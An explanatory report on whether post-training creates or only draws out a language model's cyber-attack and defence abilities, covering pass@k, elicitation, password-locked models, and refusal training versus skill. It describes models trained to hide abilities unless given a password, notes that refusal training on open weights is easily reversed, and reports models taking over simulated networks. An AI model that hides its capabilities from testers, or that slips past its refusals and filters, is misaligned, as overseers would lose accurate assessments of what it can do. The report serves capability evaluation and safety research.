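# Whether post-training can fundamentally change a language model's adversarial capabilities

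## What do “post-training” and “adversarial capability” mean?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software or specialise in a field, which is called post-training. This may affect a model's adversarial capabilities, which are abilities that involve an opponent, such as breaking into computer systems, defending them, or resisting people who try to manipulate the model. Researchers disagree about whether post-training gives a model such abilities or mostly governs the use of abilities it had already learned from text.

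In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model built on its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the Cyber version completed 95.0 per cent of an internal set of advanced security requests, while Sol completed 1.5 per cent. The test counted how often a model responded to a request, and a response can be wrong, so the gap does not show how much better the Cyber version is at hacking. OpenAI had also trained the Cyber version both to refuse less and to get better at specialised work such as finding unknown flaws.

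OpenAI says Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the earlier GPT-5.5. So a model can decline nearly every advanced request on one test and still show considerable skill on another. The difference between refusal and inability matters to defenders as well as to people worried about misuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes many security professionals running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

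### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and usually takes most of the computing power. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six fully open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, gives an unusually complete picture of it. The team fed its largest model 15.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. The training signal is simply the token that comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as

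$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before the token $x_t$. Training adjusts the weights so that the actual next token becomes more probable. Out of this comes a base model, which has absorbed a great deal and does little of it on command. A base model that receives a question may well continue with three more questions, because lists of questions occur in its training text.

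Continued pre-training keeps the same objective but changes the data. The K2 Team trained its model on about 1.9 trillion more tokens, covering long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following, and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. Developers often call this stage mid-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its typical size as 100 to 500 billion tokens and its purpose as preparing the model for reinforcement learning. The resulting model still predicts text, but leans more towards the chosen field.

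In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies pairs: an input $x$ and the output $y$ that the model ought to give. The objective hardly differs from the one above, except that the sum runs only over the $n$ tokens of the desired output, $y_1$ to $y_n$:

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log P_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})\right]$$

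The model learns by imitation to answer in the expected form. A trainer can also teach it to refuse this way, by pairing harmful requests with polite refusals.

In preference training, a human judge, or a smaller model that predicts human judgements, scores candidate responses, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. This gives the model particular habits of tone, helpfulness and caution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that developers often skip this stage for work with checkable results.

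Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no model answer at all. It needs tasks, and a program that can check the outcome. The model makes attempts $y$ of its own, the checker returns a reward $r$, and training maximises the average reward:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The K2 Team trained five versions of its largest model in this way, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each version acted in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine while a verifier scored the results. In security training, the sandbox would hold a vulnerable program and the verifier would check for proof of a break-in. After training the five versions, the team merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, so developers do not always follow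 the conventional order of stages.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. In the simplest version of the method, the update raises the probability of each attempt in proportion to its reward, so a batch of attempts that all earn zero leaves the weights unchanged. *What Broke & Why* therefore concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* identifies information efficiency as a key difference between reinforcement learning and next-token prediction, since next-token prediction provides a token's worth of information to learn from, while a bare pass or fail carries at most one bit, however long the attempt.

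### Why the border with pre-training has blurred

For some years post-training used a very small share of training compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU hours of pre-training and 5,000 of post-training, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor announced a coding model whose post-training had used more compute than the pre-training of its base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85 per cent of the compute to additional training and reinforcement learning together.

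Those are Cursor's claims about its own product, and the company starts from other developers' base models, so it has good reason to spend its money on the later stages of training. Developers that build from scratch still follow the older pattern. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model family, reports that all of post-training took about nine days and that pre-training still used most of the GPU hours. But the best division may shift as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the ideal share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from roughly 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these estimates are a weak basis for predicting the best division for a frontier model.

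Training data that would have been kept for post-training a few years ago has also moved into earlier stages. K2-Horizon's pre-training corpus includes instruction-following text in the style of supervised fine-tuning, and its continued pre-training includes agent trajectories, which are records of a model working through a task with tools. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) goes further and proposes one formulation for both fixed text and text the model generates, so that no stage needs its own algorithm.

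Writers also disagree about whether post-training includes mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training lacks a standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, counts it as part of post-training. Suppose a developer adds a large body of security text during mid-training, and the finished model can then do something that the original base model could not. Post-training created that ability under the newsletter's definition, but under a narrower definition that covers only supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, the ability existed before post-training began. Comparisons of models before and after post-training are therefore hard to interpret unless they state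 which checkpoint they started from.

### Attack, defence and resistance

Adversarial capability is skill at tasks with an opponent, and it includes both attack and defence. Attack covers finding flaws in software, turning them into exploits (working demonstrations that someone can use a flaw to do something unauthorised) and moving through a network. Defence covers secure code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. The two overlap heavily because a defender must find an unknown flaw before fixing it, and an attacker can use the same search.

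Resistance is a model's ability to withstand attacks on itself. An attacker may word a request so that the model doesn't refuse as it was trained to, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and alter its parameters, the attacker can also retrain it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Skill at attack and resistance to attack don't necessarily improve together, so a model that writes excellent exploits may still be easy to manipulate.

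Researchers measure skill at attack with several kinds of test, which differ mainly in how much the model is given at the start. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. Success is unambiguous, which makes these tasks convenient for training as well as testing. Scores can rise very fast. OpenAI's models went from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. AISI's narrow tasks isolate single skills, such as reverse engineering or cryptography, and range from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with ten or more years in the field.

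Exploit development starts from a flaw that somebody has already found. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choosing. ExploitBench is a similar test for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, but it switches on more of the engine's protections and gives the agent less information about the flaw.

In discovery tests, a model must find unknown flaws without being given a starting point. OpenAI gives its models the current release of an open-source project and grades the severity of the flaws they find and the quality of the write-up. FrontierCyber, which the security company Irregular describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, uses real software and hardware. Such tests are better evidence of new abilities, because a model can't have memorised the write-up of an unpublished flaw. But they are harder to grade, and part of the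 score may depend on presentation. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on one of OpenAI's discovery tests, and OpenAI suspects that its reports were sometimes too short.

Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can sustain a whole operation. The Last Ones, the 32-step range that Sol completed, spans four subnets and about 20 machines, and its builders planted the attack route. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a newer range with stronger controls and no planted attack route. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that even success there is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security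 team.

### Ability, willingness and access

A model can score low on any of these tests for reasons unrelated to skill. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it will do by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. They warn that changes in default behaviour are easy to mistake for a loss of underlying skill. Their experiments cover legal and medical training of models that already follow instructions, and include no security results.

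Ability here means what the model achieves when someone makes a serious effort to get its best work. Willingness means whether it tries when a user asks. Refusals are a matter of willingness, and so is more selective restraint. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, to look for flaws and to stay within the scope its users authorise.

Access is controlled outside the model's weights. A company can check customers' identities, filter requests and monitor use, and it can change these controls overnight without retraining the model. OpenAI lifts the outer filters for approved defenders through its Daybreak programme, but Sol still refuses many of the most sensitive requests, which shows that willingness and access are separate layers. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests, so its results measure ability and provide little evidence of what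 a member of the public could obtain.

An agent's security score also depends on reliable execution, one of the categories in *CapTrack*. A model may understand a flaw perfectly and still fail because it gets a command wrong or loses track of its plan after an hour. AISI acknowledges that it can't tell from its range results whether a model lacked security skill or the ability to sustain a long task. Post-training that improves the ability to sustain long tasks will raise a security score without teaching the model any security.

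### Constraining, drawing out and creating

Post-training can have three effects on a given ability. It *constrains* the ability if the model could do the task before and now refuses or underperforms, but the skill remains in the weights and returns once someone removes the constraint. It *draws out* the ability if the base model could already do the task under favourable conditions (good prompts, tools, many attempts, light training) and the post-trained model does it readily. It *creates* the ability if the base model fails at the task even under those conditions, but the post-trained model succeeds.

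One training run can have different kinds of effects on different tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less than Sol, so some of its gain comes from removing an earlier constraint. OpenAI told Help Net Security that GPT-5.6-Cyber's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, beat its parent model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). Fewer refusals can't explain the improvement on the tasks Astra attempted, but training could still have drawn out abilities that Astra already had.

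Specialists disagree about whether post-training only draws out abilities the base model already has or also creates new ones. Interconnects holds that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies what the base model contains, and compares it to a Formula 1 team that improves its car all season on the same chassis. It grants that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new because a model sees so much in pre-training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* differs on one point, arguing that more reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before, however much computing power it used when running.

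Reinforcement learning can't reward an attempt the model never makes, but it can reward one that succeeds once in a million tries, even though that rate is effectively zero for anyone paying for the attempts. This limit also applies to each update separately. After a thousand updates, the model is making attempts that the base model would hardly ever have made, and training can reward those in turn. Whether a tester concludes that training created a capability therefore depends on how hard they tried to get it from the base model. This is why researchers report measures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds.

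To make that comparison, a tester needs the base model. Some developers of open-weight models publish the version from before post-training, so anybody can run the same security test on both. K2-Horizon includes 380 checkpoints covering every stage of training, but its team notes that developers rarely release intermediate versions. A developer may even keep secret which base model it used. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that when Cursor launched its first Composer model, one of its researchers sidestepped a direct question about whether it was built on someone else's open model. Willison (2026) also noted that the maker of Kimi K2.5 publicly confirmed, in response to outside reports, that Composer 2 was built on that model.

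Frontier laboratories keep their weights private and seldom release or report on their base models. When OpenAI compares GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol, both models are post-trained, and one has had an extra round. The comparison can show what that round added. The change from the original base model to Sol may well be larger, but it hasn't been measured publicly, so conclusions about it have to rely on smaller open models whose training may have differed in ways that outsiders can't check.

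## How can a new ability be told from one that was already there?

Suppose a tester has versions of an open-weight model from before and after post-training, and only the later version solves a certain security task. To find out whether training created the skill or drew out one the model already had, the tester has to try to get the same result from the earlier version using methods that could hardly have taught it anything. If any of them works, the ability was already there. If they all fail, the case for a new ability is stronger, though someone may later find a prompt that works.

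### Sampling the base model many times

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so a second attempt at a task can go differently from the first, and pass@k counts one success in *k* attempts as enough. Making *k* attempts once gives only a yes or a no, so testers draw a larger number of samples, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

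The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain only failures. With 10 samples and 2 successes, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, credit this estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. A benchmark's score is the average pass@*k* over its tasks.

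A score from single attempts combines how many tasks a model can solve with how reliably it solves them. For example, a base model might solve each of ten tasks with probability 0.05, while the trained model solves seven of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other three.

| Attempts allowed (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
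| 100 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

With one attempt per task, the trained model scores more than twelve times as high as the base model. The base model overtakes it by 24 attempts and solves nearly every task by 100. So this training made the model reliable on seven tasks, removed its ability to solve three others, and gave it no new abilities, although anyone limited to a single attempt would still choose the trained model. Cases like this, where the curves of success against number of attempts cross, are central to the dispute about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities.

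Zhai and colleagues call it *capability expansion* when the trained agent solves at least one problem that the base agent can't solve in any number of attempts. They call it *efficiency improvement* when both agents can solve a problem but the trained one does so more often. Taken literally, the definition of expansion is almost impossible to satisfy. A model that samples from its full range of tokens gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce a working exploit. In practice, the team stopped at 64 attempts.

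Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) warn in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* that a model may still have some chance of solving a problem it failed in all *K* samples. If a model fails 64 times out of 64, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A tester needs about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out a rate above one in 1,000 at the same confidence level.

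Liu and colleagues also give a useful way to divide up an improvement. They sort tasks into those the original model solves at once (*G*), those it fails at first but solves within *K* samples (*S*), and those it never solves in the test (*U*). The change in single-attempt accuracy after training is then exactly

$$\Delta = p_S\,\kappa_S + p_U\,\kappa_U - p_G\,\rho_G$$

where each *p* is that group's share of all tasks, each *κ* is the fraction of earlier failures that the trained model now gets right, and *ρ* is the fraction of earlier successes that it now gets wrong. Suppose that out of 100 tasks the original model solves 40 at once, another 30 with more samples, and 30 never. If training fixes 24 of the 30 that sampling had already solved and 3 of the 30 that it had not, and breaks 2 of the original 40, accuracy rises by 25 points. Only 3 of those points could possibly come from a new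 ability. In the team's own experiments some of the gain did come from problems that sampling had missed, but they drew only eight samples per problem, so those problems may simply have needed a few more tries.

Long attacks make the problem much worse. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network does, and each step succeeds or fails independently. If training raises a model's success rate per step from 80 to 98 per cent, its success rate for the whole attack rises from 0.08 to about 52 per cent. Before training, the model needs about 875 full attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A tester who allows it 64 attempts will see no success about 95 times in 100, and will probably conclude that training created the ability to carry out the attack, when it only reduced the error rate per step from one in five to one in fifty.

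Real steps aren't independent, and a model may be unable to do one of them at all, in which case it will fail the whole chain however many attempts it gets. Testers can't distinguish this model from one that is merely unreliable by scoring only the whole attack, so they need to score the steps as well. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten capture-the-flag machines, using public write-ups to divide each one into checkpoints such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. In preliminary runs, no agent captured the final flag on any machine, so a count of solved machines would have given every agent zero. In the full test, the best model completed 35 per cent of the checkpoints on average. The study excluded expensive models, so the scores are a poor guide to what frontier models can do, but the method is good for comparing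 a model before and after training. If every checkpoint becomes a little more likely, the model has become more reliable, whereas training may have added a new ability if the model now often reaches a checkpoint it never reached before.

### Prompts, tools and light training

The figure of 875 attempts applies only if the model starts over after every slip. If an agent scaffold can check each step and repeat the ones that failed, the same 80 per cent model finishes the chain after 40 step attempts on average. Better software can therefore close a seemingly enormous gap without any training, so a comparison is fair only if both models have the best scaffold available.

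Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods of elicitation. A developer can prompt and scaffold a helpful-only model, one trained to assist without refusing, or fine-tune a model on the task of interest. Using a helpful-only model prevents the tester from mistaking a refusal for a lack of skill.

A test for an existing ability has to limit what the prompt contains, because a long enough prompt can supply the skill itself. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as *exhibiting* a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs, and as *possessing* it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. In the paper's example, translating single words from French, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but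 can't include a French–English dictionary. By the same standard, a security tester can tell the model to act as an experienced penetration tester but can't include a write-up of the solution.

The number of turns matters as well as the number of attempts. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to identify the director before it can search for the nationality, so an agent limited to one search can't look up the answer however often it tries. They therefore measure pass@(k,T), where *k* is the number of attempts and *T* is the number of rounds of interaction in each. Network attacks also depend on earlier steps, since the right move on the second machine depends on what the attacker finds on the first. A base model that fails within five turns may succeed if given ten.

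If prompts and tools don't work, the tester can train the model very slightly. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95 per cent. A hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold 200 bytes, about as much as a couple of sentences. A complicated skill seems unlikely to fit into that, so the rest of the model must already have contained most of it. The paper presents this as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching, and "possible" is fair because nobody has established how many trained parameters would be too many to count as elicitation.

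Testers can also look at transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike those in the training set. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained base models from the Qwen2.5 family on 3,000 examples from one of six fields at a time, then tested each model in all six. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when the training examples came from another field. At logic puzzles, simulating what a program does, and answering questions about tables, they mostly improved only after training in the same field. If a model gets better at algebra after training on tables, it is probably drawing on what it learned in pre-training, because reading tables doesn't teach algebra.

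The inference is weaker in the other direction. If a model improves in a field only after training on examples from that field, the skill may be new, or the model may already have had it and unrelated examples didn't bring it out. Cheng and colleagues hypothesize that the difference between fields comes from how much of each the base model saw in pre-training.

### Hiding a known ability on purpose

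None of these tests can be checked against a known answer, so if light training fails to bring out an ability, the tester can't tell whether the method was too weak or the ability was absent. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with abilities they had hidden themselves.

For the coding task, the researchers fine-tuned a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on two kinds of example. They paired prompts containing a password with good solutions, and prompts without it with poor solutions of the kind that a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, produces. The resulting model wrote good code only when the prompt contained the password. The researchers made similar models for mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

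Hidden performance was often easy to recover. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of it, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, including subjects that the team had locked with a different password.

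Recovery failed or fell short in several cases, and these matter more for judging security results. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked model above Llama's own level but often left it far below its hidden best, no matter how many the team used. This is a problem for testing a model that might be better than its examiners, because nobody can write the demonstrations that would reveal its full ability. Demonstrations from a field the team had never locked also did little to restore ability in the locked fields.

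The results of reinforcement learning depended heavily on the starting point. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round and was trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the performance on coding and on explaining mistakes. In mathematics, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which hardly ever gets an answer right, so there was very little success to reward and training went much worse. When the locked model produced random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. All of these models were built to have the ability, so the failure of reinforcement learning to bring out a skill is poor evidence that a model lacks it.

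The locked models may have been unusually easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it, and they acknowledge that natural hidden abilities may be less prominent. In a small test with 18-million-parameter models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by later fine-tuning. A base model's knowledge of security comes from text scattered across its pre-training data, without similar targeted training. Producing a skill with a handful of examples is therefore strong evidence that the model already had it, but failing to produce the skill doesn't settle whether it did.

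### Counting what the training data supplied

If an existing ability needs only a few examples to appear, then the amount of information a model takes from its training data should show whether the training was teaching it or drawing something out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records how unlikely it considered the correct answer, in bits. The tester adds these up and subtracts what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

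$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model after the first *i* − 1 examples, $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer $y_i$, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average $\ell$ on examples it hasn't seen. The difference is the excess description length, an estimate of how much generally useful information the model took from the data.

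Suppose two models are trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, where pure guessing gives a loss of one bit per question. The first model guesses on the first ten questions, then identifies the task and has a loss of 0.1 bits on each remaining question. Its total loss is 109 bits. The finished model would have a total loss of 100 bits on the same questions, so the excess is 9 bits. The second model improves slowly, averaging 0.6 bits per question over the whole run, and also ends at 0.1. Its excess is 500 bits. Both end up equally good, but the second model had to get far more information from the data.

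Donoway and colleagues use simple theoretical cases to show how to interpret the excess. If the labels are random, the excess is zero on average, no matter how much computing power goes into memorising them. If the model already has 1,024 possible rules that seem equally likely, a single example that fits only one of them removes ten bits of uncertainty. By contrast, if a task has 100 separate concepts and the model must see all of them before it can generalise, it needs about 520 randomly drawn examples on average, and each example becomes more valuable as the set nears completion. They also warn that learning the expected format of an answer produces a burst of progress early in training. In a security test, a model that has only learned to submit a flag properly could therefore appear to have learned to find one.

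*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, sometimes just a few bits from one example. But the formula needs a correct answer for each training example. Reinforcement learning on vulnerable software provides only a check at the end of each long attempt, so the measure can't be applied to it directly.

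A cruder control that does work for reinforcement learning is to repeat the training with rewards that contain no information. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which random or even incorrect rewards substantially improved mathematics scores, especially in Qwen models and much less in other families. Such rewards can't have taught the models any mathematics. A security team that reports gains from rewarding captured flags could repeat the training with the rewards shuffled, and count only the difference between the two runs as ability the training may have taught.

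### Where the tests go wrong

With repeated sampling, a model can get a question right by luck. On a question with four options, blind guessing gives at least one correct answer in eight tries 90 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, took eight samples and checked only the chosen option, so some of their recovered problems may be lucky guesses. Models don't guess blindly, however. On their test questions, extra sampling rescued only about 2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that it tends to repeat the same wrong answer. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether some code contains a flaw, but a capture-the-flag string is too long to guess.

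Sampling settings can change the result too. Temperature controls how freely a model picks unlikely tokens, and top-p cuts off the least likely ones. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made outputs less varied, which probably lowers pass@k at large *k*. A higher temperature or a looser top-p recovered some of the loss. The pattern also varied with the task and model size. They call pass@k "informative but not exhaustive" and recommend interpreting it with caution. At a minimum, testers should tune the settings separately for each model, since a setting that suits the base model may handicap the trained one.

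Small differences between a base model and a trained one may be noise. As a control, Zhai and colleagues tested their agents on 100 mathematics problems, without tools. The training had included no mathematics, yet the trained agent solved three problems that the base agent had not, and failed three that the base agent had solved. On questions that needed one search to build on another, the trained agent solved five that the base agent had not, and failed one that the base agent had solved. This is encouraging, but a handful of tasks in a hundred is weak evidence of a new ability.

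Contamination, where test material turns up in the training data, can make a model seem to have a skill it lacks. The skill will seem to have been there already if the base model memorised a published solution, or to have come from post-training if the solution was in the post-training data. Testing on new tasks is the best protection. Cheng and colleagues found problems in their own collection where a weaker model matched the recorded answer more often than a stronger one did. The recorded answer was often wrong, and they suspect that the weaker model had already been trained on the problem with its wrong answer. Al-Kaswan and colleagues filtered known write-ups out of their agents' search results, but the machines and write-ups are public, so the models may have been trained on them.

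Finally, nearly all of these tests let the model fail for free. Al-Kaswan and colleagues restored both the attacking machine and the target after every run, which makes the attempts independent and the results reproducible. A live network has people watching it. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that defenders notice a failed attempt with probability *d*, and that the attack ends once they do. The chance of succeeding before they notice is

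$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

If defenders notice one failure in ten, the model that was 80 per cent reliable per step completes the 32-step chain about 0.8 per cent of the time, even with unlimited attempts, compared with about 92 per cent for the 98 per cent model. If no failures were noticed, both would eventually succeed, so a pass@k curve hides most of the difference that matters to defenders.

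Not all attacks expose the attacker in this way. Someone who has a copy of a program can look for flaws in it privately and fail thousands of times, so a large *k* is realistic if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. Running an exploit shows whether it works, but if only one of a hundred vulnerability reports describes a real flaw, someone still has to read through them to find it.

### When to call a change fundamental

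No finite test can show that a base model's chance of success is zero, so a practical standard has to set a limit on attempts. The tester should set this limit before seeing the results, based on how many attempts a real attacker or defender could make. For work that someone can do offline, a reasonable bar is that the earlier model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model succeeds at least half the time. Both figures are conventions. On a live target the limit might be only a few attempts, and the results would then reflect the model's reliability more than what it could ever do.

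The earlier model should be the checkpoint from immediately before the training in question, and it should get every advantage the trained model gets: the same tools, the same number of turns, no refusals, and prompts and sampling settings tuned for it. It should also get a light fine-tune on a few dozen good demonstrations from other tasks. The test tasks should be newer than both models' training data, and the gain should be clearly larger than the difference between two runs of the same model, or between training with real and shuffled rewards.

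For a long attack, the tester should apply the bar to each necessary step, with the earlier steps already done. Otherwise the 32-step chain would count as a new ability, because the weaker model's success rate of 0.08 per cent is below one in 1,000, even though that model could do each step 80 per cent of the time. Going from 80 to 98 per cent per step is a large gain in reliability, and on a defended network it may matter more than a new skill would. A change is fundamental only if the earlier model almost always failed at some necessary step, or could do each step separately but almost never combined them, even with a scaffold to keep track of the plan.

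## Does safety training remove the ability to attack, or only the willingness?

On present evidence, safety training mostly changes whether a model will attack and leaves most of its skill in place. The evidence comes from comparing versions of the same commercial model, and from experiments in which researchers suppressed a model's knowledge and then tried to recover it. The best of those experiments concern biology, so it is uncertain how far they apply to hacking.

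### Versions of the same model

OpenAI tested four versions of its models on its set of advanced security requests, which involved chaining exploits, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges on a system.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

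Removing the filters around Sol raised its score by only half a point, so almost all the refusals come from Sol's own training. The small change doesn't show that the filters are weak, because a filter can only block an answer the model would otherwise give, and Sol would answer only 2 requests in 100. The filters would have many more answers to block if somebody found a wording that got past Sol's own refusals.

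The test counts responses whether or not they are correct, so neither a low score nor a high one is a good guide to skill. In one example OpenAI published, a user asks for a tool that bypasses the protection on passwords and cookies stored on a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, and the other three versions declined. Sol's refusal doesn't show whether it could have written the tool.

Sol's ability can be judged only from tests that it attempts. It attempts exploit development in controlled environments, and it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard setting of ExploitBench, a hard exploit test. Yet Sol declined 98 per cent of one set of requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 per cent of them. Sol's ExploitBench result is difficult to explain if refusal training had removed the skill. The 93-point gap must be largely a difference in willingness, although OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber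 for skill, and Sol might have got some of the extra answers wrong.

The next generation shows the same pattern. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused every task in a test called RemoteExploitBench, even with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. Astra's score of zero therefore measures only its refusals. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks. This result is more informative than GPT-5.6-Cyber's identical score because the exploits had to work in this test. OpenAI said that the only task GPT-6 Cyber failed involved an exploit it couldn't get to work remotely. If that one failure accounts for the missing 5 per cent, the test has about 20 tasks.

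In a separate AISI test with safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra took over the simulated company network Zero Energy in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It started with access to the network but no login for the company's Windows domains, and the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The range was easier to attack than a well-defended network because nobody was responding to alerts, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But it still took considerable skill, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. "Safeguards disabled" can mean no filters, a version with less refusal training, or both, so the result can't be attributed to removing either one. Either way, a general lack of skill can't explain Astra's zero on RemoteExploitBench.

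Developers can also train willingness more selectively. OpenAI tested whether its Cyber models would leave services outside the approved scope alone without a prompt to guide them. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 94.49 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93 per cent, so the rate of violations fell almost eightyfold. ETV Bharat also reports that the newer model was better at writing exploits. If restraint worked by reducing skill, it should have been worse.

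### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic puts most of its cyber restrictions outside the model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with "identical model weights". Anthropic sells Fable to the general public and offers Mythos to vetted users under looser restrictions. Both contain whatever refusals Anthropic trained into the weights, so any difference between them comes from the software around the model.

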